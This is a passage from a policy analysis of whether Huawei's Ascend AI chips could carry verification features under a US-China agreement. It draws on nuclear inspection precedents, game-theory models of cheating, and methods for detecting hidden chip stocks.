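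Huawei will still lose some sales over security worries. Tom's Hardware notes that industry observers expect these worries to be an obstacle in South Korea, where Huawei is competing mainly on price. Attestation backed by an outside laboratory might help there. That would give Huawei a reason to reassure Korean companies, but they would probably be satisfied with proof that their own data was safe.

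### When foreign rules changed Chinese products

European rules have changed Chinese hardware before. When the EU restricted lead and several other hazardous substances in electronics in 2006, Chinese factories changed their solder, and China introduced its own version of the rule in 2007. Europe was a huge market, and the change gave foreigners no information about the factories' customers.

The Pentagon's security module spread too, but China had already standardised its own equivalent with Chinese encryption methods. If attestation became a normal requirement for AI chips, Beijing could again supply its own version and keep control of the keys.

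Huawei's experience in Britain is closer to what governance features would involve. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where British security engineers examined its telecoms equipment, with oversight from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The engineers looked at source code and reported serious flaws. They also struggled to confirm that the software in the equipment had been built from that code, and inspectors of an Ascend chip would have the same difficulty. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improvements.

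Huawei therefore accepted years of intrusive foreign inspection to keep a valuable export market. But Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, after American sanctions cut the company off from chip suppliers and made its future products harder to assess. Huawei would remember that inspection did not save the business. The centre also examined only equipment that Huawei sold in Britain, so Beijing gave up no information about its own networks.

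Customers' security demands can even lead a company to make its product share less data. After the US Army stopped using DJI's drones in 2017 over security concerns, the Chinese company added a mode that cuts the drone's control app off from the internet. Many foreign buyers of Ascend would similarly want a chip that can prove to its owner that its software is genuine but sends nothing to anyone else.

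### Too few sales to pay for the feature

At Aarne and Petrie's illustrative overhead, adding security hardware to all of Huawei's 2026 output would cost at least $1.5 billion. The three sales in the table would together bring in about $700 million in revenue, and much less in profit. Huawei could add the hardware only to exported chips for $35 million to $70 million, but then foreign demand would not lead it to add the hardware to chips in China.

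Even that revenue would not all be extra, since Huawei cannot meet demand at home and each exported chip is one fewer for a Chinese customer. Home demand is also growing, as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips after Washington restricted their use of Nvidia chips abroad, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). Huawei may still export a few thousand chips to build a reputation and attract foreign software developers, but foreign buyers have little power to dictate the chips' design.

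Chinese customers have much more leverage over Huawei. Banks and ministries that rent Ascend chips in China have the same reasons as the Malaysian hospital to check the hardware. China's national standard for protecting computer networks, in force since 2019, already describes systems that verify their own software at startup and send the results to a security centre. If attestation becomes standard on Ascend chips, it will probably be for these buyers, with Huawei or a Chinese authority holding the keys.

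Foreign buyers could have more influence over who checks those keys. A Malaysian tender could require that a laboratory chosen by the buyer audit how Huawei issues them, and that the buyer be able to verify signatures without contacting Huawei. Beijing would have much less reason to object than if the reports went to Washington. The laboratory would also learn how to test Ascend's security hardware, which would help inspectors if China and the United States ever agreed on checks.

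Malaysia could also decide on its own to share reports from chips on its territory with an international body. Beijing could not easily prevent a host country from doing this, although it could tell Huawei not to sell there. Small foreign sites may be worth checking because the 1,408 training chips offered to Egypt, running at half their top speed, could in about 16 days pass the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

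## What do nuclear deals that traded technology for inspection show?

Foreign customers buy too few Ascend chips to set conditions on them. Suppliers of nuclear technology have had far more influence over their customers, and since the 1950s they have traded that technology for inspectors' access to other countries' plants. These trades are the closest precedents for offering China memory or chipmaking tools in exchange for governance features.

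### The exchange in treaty and law

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the exchange in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He wanted an international agency to help countries use nuclear energy for electricity, farming and medicine. The United States began supplying other countries with research reactors and training, and in 1957 governments founded the IAEA to spread the technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

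Early suppliers often relied on promises. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully, but no inspectors checked that it did. India made plutonium in the reactor and used it in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange of technology for inspection a general rule. Article III of the treaty, published by UNODA as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material they produce themselves. Other parties may not supply them with such material, or the specialised equipment to make it, unless safeguards apply. In return, Article IV confirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear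 energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection, and it defines them as states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which includes China because it first tested one in 1964.

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act sets the terms for American nuclear exports, and Congress tightened it in 1978 after India's nuclear test. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, which codifies the section, requires the buyer to keep safeguards on whatever the United States supplies, and on any plutonium or other weapons-usable material made with it, for as long as the buyer has them, even if the agreement ends. The buyer may not reprocess American fuel without American consent. The agreement must also let the United States demand its goods back if the buyer tests a bomb, and must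 require IAEA inspection of the buyer's whole civil programme, but these last two conditions do not apply to nuclear-weapon states such as China.

Governments have applied the exchange in very different ways.

| Deal | Offer | Condition | Timetable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | American reactors and fuel | Peaceful use, visits, and an end to Chinese help for other countries' bomb programmes | Signed 1985, implemented 1998 | China ended nuclear cooperation with Iran and bought four reactors |
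| US and India | Access to world nuclear trade | Inspection of India's civil plants | Announced 2005, in force 2008 | 14 of 22 reactors due under safeguards by 2014 |
| US and North Korea | Fuel oil and two reactors | Freeze, then dismantling, of plutonium plants | Signed 1994, reactors due 2003 | Freeze held until 2002, then collapsed |
| US and Britain, to non-nuclear states | IAEA access to their own civil plants | Other states join the treaty and accept inspection | Offered 1967, in force 1978 and 1980 | West Germany and Japan joined |

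### China's thirteen-year wait

The United States and China began negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1981. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, China objected that an American veto over reprocessing would infringe its sovereignty. It also "adamantly refused" IAEA safeguards on American supplies. The two sides settled for exchanges of information and visits by American officials, and the United States promised not to use its consent rights to hold back China's nuclear industry out of commercial rivalry.

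Congress let the agreement stand in December 1985 but blocked exports until the president certified, among other things, that the visits would be effective and that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons. Neither Ronald Reagan nor George H. W. Bush certified this, because of evidence that China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation.

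China asked for the agreement again in 1997, when President Jiang Zemin was preparing for a state visit to Washington and American companies hoped for a share of a market worth up to $50 billion. China joined a committee of nuclear exporters. It also agreed to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran and to end existing cooperation after finishing two small projects, according to the Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord*. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, Clinton (1998) certified that the conditions were met. He told Congress that American officials could keep an inventory of everything supplied and confirm its use through visits for as long as the items stayed in China.

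China kept its promise on nuclear cooperation with Iran. The Congressional Research Service reviewed public American intelligence reports for 1997 to 2011 and found no sign of it. But Chinese companies continued to sell missile parts and other sensitive goods to Iran, and China built reactors in Pakistan that appear to break the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of nuclear exporters.

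China later accepted a similar exchange with Australia under a nuclear cooperation agreement that took effect in 2007. The Congressional Research Service cites an Australian government report that accounted for all the nuclear material covered by the agreement and found that China had used none of it for non-peaceful purposes in 2013.

In chip talks with Washington, China's negotiators would probably start from their country's nuclear agreement with the United States. That is an awkward precedent for Washington because the visits covered only American supplies, and American officials gained no right to enter reactors that China had built for itself. On the same terms, a chip deal would cover only Huawei's Ascend chips that contained foreign memory, leaving out most of the company's output.

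The sale also helped China become a competitor. In 2007, Westinghouse, an American reactor company, agreed to supply four reactors for about $8 billion and to transfer the technology. By 2015, China had developed a larger version and planned to export it.

### India's own reactors

India is a closer parallel to Ascend because it opened reactors it had built itself to inspection. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States organised the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict nuclear trade and cut off its own exports to India. By 2005, India could design and build power reactors without help, but its mines did not produce enough uranium to run them at full power. Huawei today also has the designs and factories but lacks an input.

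*U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr, 2011) describes a plan under which India would put eight of its own reactors under IAEA inspection. Six others were already covered, so the total would reach 14 out of 22. India kept the remaining eight out of inspection, along with its enrichment plants, most of its reprocessing, and its fast breeder reactors, which can produce a lot of plutonium. It also excluded some plants simply because they were on strategically important sites.

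India could accept inspection because the inspectors would never enter its weapons plants. But critics pointed out that if imported uranium ran the civil reactors, India could save more of its own uranium for bombs.

The same could happen with memory. Suppose China can make enough HBM for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs a year and commercial data centres need 150,000 of them, leaving 90,000 for the military. If Washington supplied memory for the commercial chips, China could give the military all 240,000 chips that use its own memory. Every commercial chip would pass inspection, but the military would get 150,000 more uninspected chips a year than it would otherwise. An agreement would need some limit on chips exempt from inspection. India never had to accept such a limit on its military reactors.

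India also protected itself against a cut-off. The chairman of its Atomic Energy Commission said India would classify a plant as civilian only if the plant benefited from full nuclear trade. India's agreement with the IAEA refers to a strategic reserve of fuel and to unspecified "corrective measures" India may take if foreign supplies stop. The IAEA's director general replied that the specific clauses on ending safeguards overrode this language. Beijing would probably ask for a similar reserve of memory, which would weaken any arrangement that relied on small, regular deliveries.

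India had to change course at home to reach its nuclear deal with the United States. Left-wing parties withdrew their support over the deal in July 2008, and the government narrowly survived a confidence vote. The United States needed a new law, the agreement of the IAEA's board and a consensus of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and getting all three took more than three years. A deal with China on chipmaking tools would similarly need the agreement of the Netherlands and Japan.

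American companies gained little from the India-US nuclear deal. India signed fuel agreements with France, Russia and Kazakhstan, but a 2010 Indian law made reactor suppliers liable for accidents, and The Diplomat's *The India-US Nuclear Deal* (2025) noted that nobody had built an American-designed reactor there. CSIS's *Back in Play* explains that India has since effectively removed that liability. Even so, an American industry delegation was discussing progress on Westinghouse's planned reactors as late as May 2026, according to New Kerala's *India's Nuclear Expansion* (2026). The deal affected other countries less than critics had predicted, and The Diplomat concludes that it did not weaken the wider non-proliferation system.

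### North Korea's staged deliveries

In 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples in North Korea that did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. After a crisis over access, the two governments signed a deal that matched deliveries to North Korean steps. The IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) sets out this order:

1. Within a month, North Korea freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant, and the IAEA monitors the freeze.
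2. Within three months, the United States begins deliveries of heavy oil, which rise to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy the frozen reactors would have produced.
3. An American-led consortium builds two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003.
4. Once much of the work is complete, but before key nuclear components arrive, North Korea lets the IAEA settle how much plutonium it made in the past.
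5. North Korea finishes dismantling its old reactors when the new ones are complete.

North Korea would receive the nuclear components, the most valuable parts, only after it had given its fullest account of its nuclear program. A half-built reactor is of little use without those components, so Washington could show good faith through years of construction before it handed over anything dangerous.

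The IAEA monitored North Korea's frozen nuclear plants for eight years. KEDO, the consortium that ran the project, lists them as a small working reactor, two much larger ones under construction and a partly built reprocessing plant. The small reactor alone could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, so the freeze probably prevented at least half a dozen bombs.

The deal collapsed over a different route to the bomb, uranium enrichment. In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. According to *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea announced in December that it would restart its plants, and it expelled the inspectors on the last day of the year. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. Construction of the reactors was far behind schedule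 by then. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

Delivering in stages limited what Washington lost, since North Korea never received the nuclear components, but it did not protect the inspections. When KEDO cut off the oil to punish a violation at one site, the IAEA could no longer monitor the plants where the freeze was working. A scheme that traded memory chips for location checks would have the same weakness if Washington could respond to a hidden cluster only by stopping every delivery. Withholding part of each delivery would be safer, because Beijing would still have something to lose by turning off the remaining reports.

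### Inspectors in American and British plants

During the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries objected that inspection would apply to their civil plants but not to those of their competitors in nuclear-weapon states. They feared extra costs and the theft of commercial secrets. Article III partly addresses these concerns by requiring that safeguards not hamper economic development.

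In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson also offered to let the IAEA inspect any American nuclear plant except those with direct importance for national security. Britain made a similar offer within days. West Germany joined the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, before either offer had taken legal effect. Both countries evidently cared more about the principle and a credible promise than about how many American plants the agency would visit. The agency has inspected only a few, because it prefers to spend its money where diversion is more likely.

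This small concession removed a serious objection, and it is the best historical support for putting matching features on American chips. But West Germany and Japan depended on American military protection, had already agreed in broad terms to give up nuclear weapons, and did not ask the United States to reduce its arsenal to their level. Beijing would want to know how a chip deal affected the balance of power, and a few visits to data centres in Virginia would not change that balance.

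Three years after China signed its agreement with Washington, which did not include IAEA safeguards, it signed a similar voluntary agreement with the IAEA that lets the agency inspect plants on a list China draws up. China may have found it easier to let an international body into sites it had chosen itself than to accept safeguards as an American condition. Negotiators on chips could begin with such a list, but it would reveal nothing about the sites left off it.

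### Checking a warhead without seeing it

To confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads, inspectors can measure the gamma rays and neutrons that plutonium gives off. A good detector can use them to tell whether an object contains a warhead, but the same measurements would also reveal the warhead's secret design.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to inspect plutonium without revealing secret measurements, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. They put the detectors and a simple computer behind an information barrier, which shows inspectors only a red or green light. The computer checks whether plutonium is present, whether it is weapons-grade (less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239) and whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. Inspectors learn that an object passed all three tests, but not its exact mass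 or shape.

A plain lump of plutonium would pass these tests even though it isn't a warhead. Physicists at Princeton proposed a stricter method in 2014 that compares each object with a warhead known to be genuine. Suppose that when inspectors fire neutrons at a genuine warhead, 300 reach one detector and 450 reach another. Before the test, the host country secretly loads those detectors with counts of 700 and 550. A genuine warhead then brings both to 1,000, apart from random variation, so inspectors see the same total at every detector. A fake with a different shape produces uneven totals.

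The host could cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake. So the host prepares two sets, and inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. If one set is matched to a fake, the inspectors have a 50 percent chance of exposing the cheating. Over five rounds, cheating would go undetected only about 3 percent of the time.

The sealed facility for re-running a sample of a data centre's work also gives inspectors only a yes or no. The company's hashes play a role like that of the secret counts, because the company must commit to them before inspectors choose the sample. But the records in a sample come from the owner's machines, and the owner could edit them, which a host cannot do to a warhead's radiation. A network tap or some other independent source therefore has to show that the records are complete.

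Engineers have built and demonstrated information barriers, but no arms treaty has used one to confirm that a warhead is real. Treaty negotiators chose simpler claims to verify. Under the 2010 New START treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors only to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were not warheads. Chip inspectors might similarly confirm that a hall in a military data centre contains no AI accelerators, or that any accelerators there have no power. They would learn much less than from checking a training run, but the inspection would expose almost nothing and would not need new technology.

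### Where chips differ from reactors

China's need will probably fade sooner than India's did. India's uranium shortage came from its geology, which engineering could not change, whereas China lacks HBM because its factories cannot yet make it well, and they are improving.

Nuclear fuel also gives a supplier more lasting influence than memory chips do. A modern power reactor can run for 60 years and needs new fuel about every 18 months, so its owner has to refuel about 40 times. A chipmaker buys the memory for each AI chip once, and the chip loses most of its value in about five years. Servicing chipmaking tools is closer to supplying fuel, because a factory keeps needing parts.

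Permanent safeguards would mean little if they applied only to chips containing supplied memory, since Huawei would soon replace those chips with ones that didn't use it. Section 123 offers a better model because its safeguards also cover the plutonium that a supplied reactor produces. A similar rule for chipmaking would require a governance feature on every AI chip made with a foreign lithography machine. Beijing would fiercely resist such a rule, and inspectors would need the machine's logs to identify the chips it covered. But Washington should still require at least this much in return for a machine, because it could not take the machine back.

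Banned computation also leaves no physical trace. Uranium dust can stay on a wall for years, so the IAEA wipes surfaces with cotton cloths, and it was able to contradict North Korea's account of its plutonium. When a training run ends, the operator can clear the chips' memory and start another job. Electricity records may show that the site was busy, but not what it was computing, and the finished model fits on a portable drive. Inspectors therefore have to collect evidence while the chips are working. If reports stop for three months during a trade dispute, long enough for a banned training run, nobody can reconstruct what happened.

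Computing power is also a less stable measure for inspectors than plutonium. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and better software has not forced it to lower that figure. AI developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, so an agreed limit on training would need regular revision, and each revision would reopen negotiations over the deal.

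Despite such differences, Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study of verification methods, concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had managed. That is plausible as a judgement about engineering, especially as AI chips, like enriched uranium, come from very few factories, but it leaves open whether a state as powerful as China would let inspectors in.

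*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA depends on the consent of the states it inspects and cannot enforce anything itself. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. North Korea needed oil and India needed uranium when they made their deals, but even in 1985, when China had no nuclear power stations in operation, it refused terms that Washington routinely imposed on others. China now builds reactors for export and controls most of the world's rare earths. Its negotiators could reasonably ask for the lighter treatment that American law already gives nuclear-weapon states, under which Washington would check only what it supplies and not what China makes for itself.

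## If China agreed, would it put the features on all its chips?

China would probably not put the features on all its chips. Any agreement Beijing would sign is likely to exempt some of them, and Beijing might secretly hold back others. How much this matters depends on what the chips without the features could compute and how soon outsiders would notice them.

### Ways to comply in part

The narrowest way to comply would be to put the features only on exported chips. That might satisfy foreign customers, but it would reveal nothing about computing inside China. China could also cover civilian chips and exempt its armed forces, or cover new chips and leave out those already in service. Foreign chips, especially smuggled ones, would be another gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that export controls alone do not let officials detect chips that pass through third countries.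 Washington therefore has no complete list to compare with a Chinese declaration.

These gaps add up. Based on ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, not counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. If Huawei adds another year's output at its 2026 rate, 880,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 2.68 million. The exemption and the pace of rollout below are invented.

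| Rule | Computing power covered (H100-equivalents) | Share of the total in China |
|---|---|---|
| Features on every new Ascend | 880,000 | 33% |
| The same, but a tenth of the chips go to exempt military sites | 792,000 | 30% |
| The same, and only half of the civilian chips carry features in the first year | 396,000 | 15% |
| Features on exported Ascends only | 0 | 0% |

Even if Beijing kept every promise in the third row, 85 percent of the computing power in China could still be unchecked after a year. That share would fall as owners replaced their old chips.

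Other gaps would be violations. A factory could make more chips than it reports, or an owner could record working chips as broken or lost in transit. This could happen without orders from Beijing. In the mid-2010s, some local officials in northern China under-reported pollution from their factories until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials who want data centres in their province might protect a cloud company in the same way.

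### When cheating pays

A state that considers only its own advantage will cheat when

*G* > *p* × *L*

Here *G* is what China gains by cheating, *p* is the chance that others detect it, and *L* is the penalty they then impose. If the gain is worth 10 units and the penalty 20, inspectors need at least a 50 percent chance of catching the violation to deter cheating. If the penalty is 40, a 25 percent chance is enough.

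The penalty may shrink while the agreement is in force. If Washington's only response to cheating is to stop selling memory, *L* falls as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. Once foreign memory is worth less than 10 units to Beijing, it gains by cheating even if detection is certain. Ending American restraint in AI development would be a more durable penalty, because China has no domestic substitute for that restraint.

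### Aarne and Petrie's stability model

Aarne and Petrie apply similar reasoning to two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI development. If one cheats and the other finds out, both abandon the limits and race. Their model has four quantities:

- the value to each side of keeping the agreement, which they set at 1
- *V*, the value of winning the race without a catastrophe
- *q*, the chance that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides
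- *w*, the chance that the side that cheats first wins the race

Losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth 0. A cheater's expected payoff is therefore *V* × (1 − *q*) × *w*, and the agreement is stable if that is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *V* and 0.1 for *q*. With those values, cheating is worthwhile only if *w* is above 0.74, so a government would need odds of about three to one of winning. They think inspectors could detect violations fast enough to make such odds very unlikely. If inspectors caught every violation immediately, neither side would get a head start and *w* would be close to 0.5.

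The result depends heavily on *V*. A state that wanted all the territory and resources it could get might set *V* between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would set it near 1. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. At 2, cheating is the better choice once *w* is above 0.56, only slightly better than even odds. Above about 2.2, cheating is the better choice even if inspectors catch every violation immediately. Someone who expects the first country with superhuman AI to dominate the world permanently would choose a high value and have little faith in any agreement that relied on inspection alone.

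A greater danger makes the agreement more stable. Aarne and Petrie base *q* on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. They raise the figure to 10 percent because the researchers were allowing for possible cooperation between governments. When *q* is above 1 − 1/*V*, cheating is never worthwhile, however good the odds of winning. For a *V* of 1.5, this threshold is one in three. (Their report gives the threshold as 1/*V*, which does not follow from their inequality.)

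The model is also relevant to the choice between reporting and enforcement. Under a verification-only agreement, a state that catches the other cheating can respond at once because its own chips are unrestricted. But both sides would then have large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so the race that followed could be very fast. With enforcement features, a state that found a way around them would gain a bigger lead, since its rival's chips would still be restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this risk might make some governments less willing to sign, which is another reason for Beijing and Washington to start with reporting.

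Aarne and Petrie list several simplifications in their model. They treat losing a race to another country as equal to suffering a catastrophe. Most governments would rather lose the race, so this makes cheating look less tempting than it is. They also treat cheating as all or nothing, and assume that the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects it. A state that kept 5 percent of its chips off the register would gain less than the model assumes, but it would be harder to catch, and its rival might not want to end the agreement over so small a violation. Partial compliance is therefore more likely than their model implies.

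### Detection has to come in time

Inspectors need to find a secret project before it succeeds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower gets 2.5 units if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 1.0 if the leader finds out in time and restarts the race. If the chance of timely detection is *p*, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is less than the 2.5 from complying when *p* is above about 32 percent.

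Inspectors could therefore deter cheating even though, at that level of monitoring, a state that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. A cautious American government would want better odds, in case it had misjudged what Beijing stood to gain. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example would cost each country more than it gained from the agreement.

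The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. A secret programme would need 12 months to overtake the leader at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months after two years, because both countries keep adding chips. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months it is no longer worth its cost. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

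In Gan's model, some concessions would also make cheating more tempting. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, a secret programme would overtake in 4.4 months instead of 12, so selling China large numbers of memory chips or tools would leave less time to respond to a violation. A deal that held China in second place would make cooperation worth less to it. In the main example, each side expects half of the control over the future. If the follower expects only 40 percent, the agreement lasts only about 3 months. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the direction of each effect is more informative than the number of months.

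### How many chips could China hide?

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too. That would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

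Chips that haven't been traced aren't necessarily hidden, and even those that have been traced may be hard to locate. Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15 percent of the world's leading chips.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like that of an ordinary building. The training times in the table assume that the chips run at half their top speed.

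| Site (H100-equivalents) | What a satellite would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 317 years |

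Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, but a state might exceed that limit in days at a site that satellites could easily miss. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the limit at 10²⁷, which a state would need far more chips to exceed in a useful time. But it could make even a large project harder to see by dividing the work among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might train a model together.

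The 10-megawatt figure comes from one test of software that classifies satellite images. It found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. Ascend chips also probably need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, which would make a Chinese site with the same computing power easier to find. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively hid its data centres, outsiders could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is more than a tenth of Huawei's expected output this year.

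Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite images with other evidence, such as the records of data centre equipment suppliers. Inspectors could also check new data centres for hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart think following chips from the factory is more reliable than looking for secret buildings. Few Chinese factories can make Ascend processors, so inspectors stationed at them could count almost all new production. They would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how one country would check that the other was policing its factories honestly, and this check would be the hardest part in China.

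### Checking one chip in a thousand

Inspectors could check a declared stock of chips by sampling it. Suppose a register lists 1.5 million Ascends, and 1,000 of them have secretly gone to a hidden site. The inspectors choose one chip in every thousand at random, 1,500 in all, and ask to see each one at short notice. By the same calculation as for doctored chips in a factory, the chance that the draw includes at least one of the missing chips is

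1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

A thousand Ascend 950DTs could pass 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days, so a yearly check would probably come too late to stop a banned training run. Monthly checks would be much better.

| Chips missing | Chance of catching at least one in a single draw | Chance over 12 monthly draws | Sample needed for a 95% chance in a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 70% | 44,000 |
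| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 450 |

Sampling can catch large diversions of registered chips with few inspections. It cannot catch chips that were never registered, because inspectors draw their samples from the register. The agreement would also need a rule for chips that owners say have failed, or China could claim that every missing chip had broken down. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

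### China's record

China has accepted few limits on its own weapons, so most of its record is about exports. It publicly rejects a three-way nuclear treaty with the United States and Russia, as AFP reported in *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026).

China's record on nuclear and missile exports was poor in the 1980s and improved in the 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). A 1983 American intelligence estimate found that China had been selling nuclear materials without IAEA safeguards, mainly to earn foreign currency. China also sold missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and in 1996 it promised not to help nuclear plants that were outside safeguards. American officials now say the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in such transfers.

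Chinese companies have continued, however. The State Department said in April 2026 that entities in China were Iran's main source of various equipment and technology for ballistic missiles. Washington raised a number of missile cases with Beijing in 2022, and most were still unresolved a year later. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said of more than 20 years of such neglect that "over time it becomes a choice".

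Beijing might treat a chip agreement similarly, keeping its own promises while doing little about companies that break them. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since Huawei and SMIC are much easier to supervise than hundreds of small exporters. But the government also has a much greater interest in the two companies' success.

In the most serious recent accusation, an American official said in February 2026 that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). International monitors had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day but could not tell what had caused them. Their network can reliably detect explosions only above about 500 tons of TNT. Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

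China calls the accusation groundless and says Washington invented it as a pretext for resuming US tests. The State Department's April 2025 compliance report had not mentioned a Chinese test, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. In 2024, the department also said that Chinese military research on marine toxins raised questions about China's compliance with the ban on biological weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

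China's record on chemical weapons is the strongest evidence that it would comply. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since allowed hundreds of international inspections, many of them at commercial chemical plants. It also appears to have kept its 1997 promise to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, at least until 2011. The chemical inspection rules applied to every member, including the United States, which suggests that China would be more likely to comply fully with a chip agreement that treated both countries alike.

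The testing dispute also shows how weak evidence can lead to deadlock when nobody can investigate further. The test-ban treaty provides ways to investigate smaller explosions, but only once it is in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. A chip agreement could end in the same deadlock if a satellite spotted a suspicious building and Beijing said it was a warehouse. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison therefore include challenge inspections, or short-notice visits to suspected sites.

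Beijing's position on such visits is unclear. In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that China was the first to raise the idea of exchanging visits to nuclear laboratories. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning denied that the US and China were discussing such visits, according to Vesti, a Russian state news outlet.

If Beijing signed an agreement, it would probably put the features on most new civilian Ascend chips, because Huawei would be building them in anyway and a large shortfall would be easy to notice. It would very probably exclude military sites, and it would be slow to declare older and smuggled chips. A modest hidden stock of chips would be hard to rule out, so Washington should not sign an agreement that would fail if China had one.

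### The same question for the United States

American officials could leave chips out in the same ways, and they would have far more to leave out. In Aarne and Petrie's model, they would also have a stronger motive to cheat. With the model's suggested values, cheating benefits a state that has more than a 74 percent chance of winning the race. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, so its leaders might well believe their chances were that good.

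A large project would be harder to hide in the United States than in China, because journalists and whistleblowers can expose it at less risk and companies disclose a lot to their investors. But the US government has run secret weapons programmes before, and China would find it difficult to detect a classified cluster covered by a military exemption.

The American government also judges its own compliance. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) begins with a section on the United States before turning to other countries. An earlier edition offered little evidence for its accusations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*. Neither Beijing nor Washington would accept such a report from the other as proof.

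The United States also missed its deadlines for destroying its stockpile under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It was due to finish by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension, but finished only in 2023. The delay was public, and inspectors monitored the destruction. A late rollout of chip features would do similarly little damage if the party behind schedule let inspectors see its chips in the meantime.

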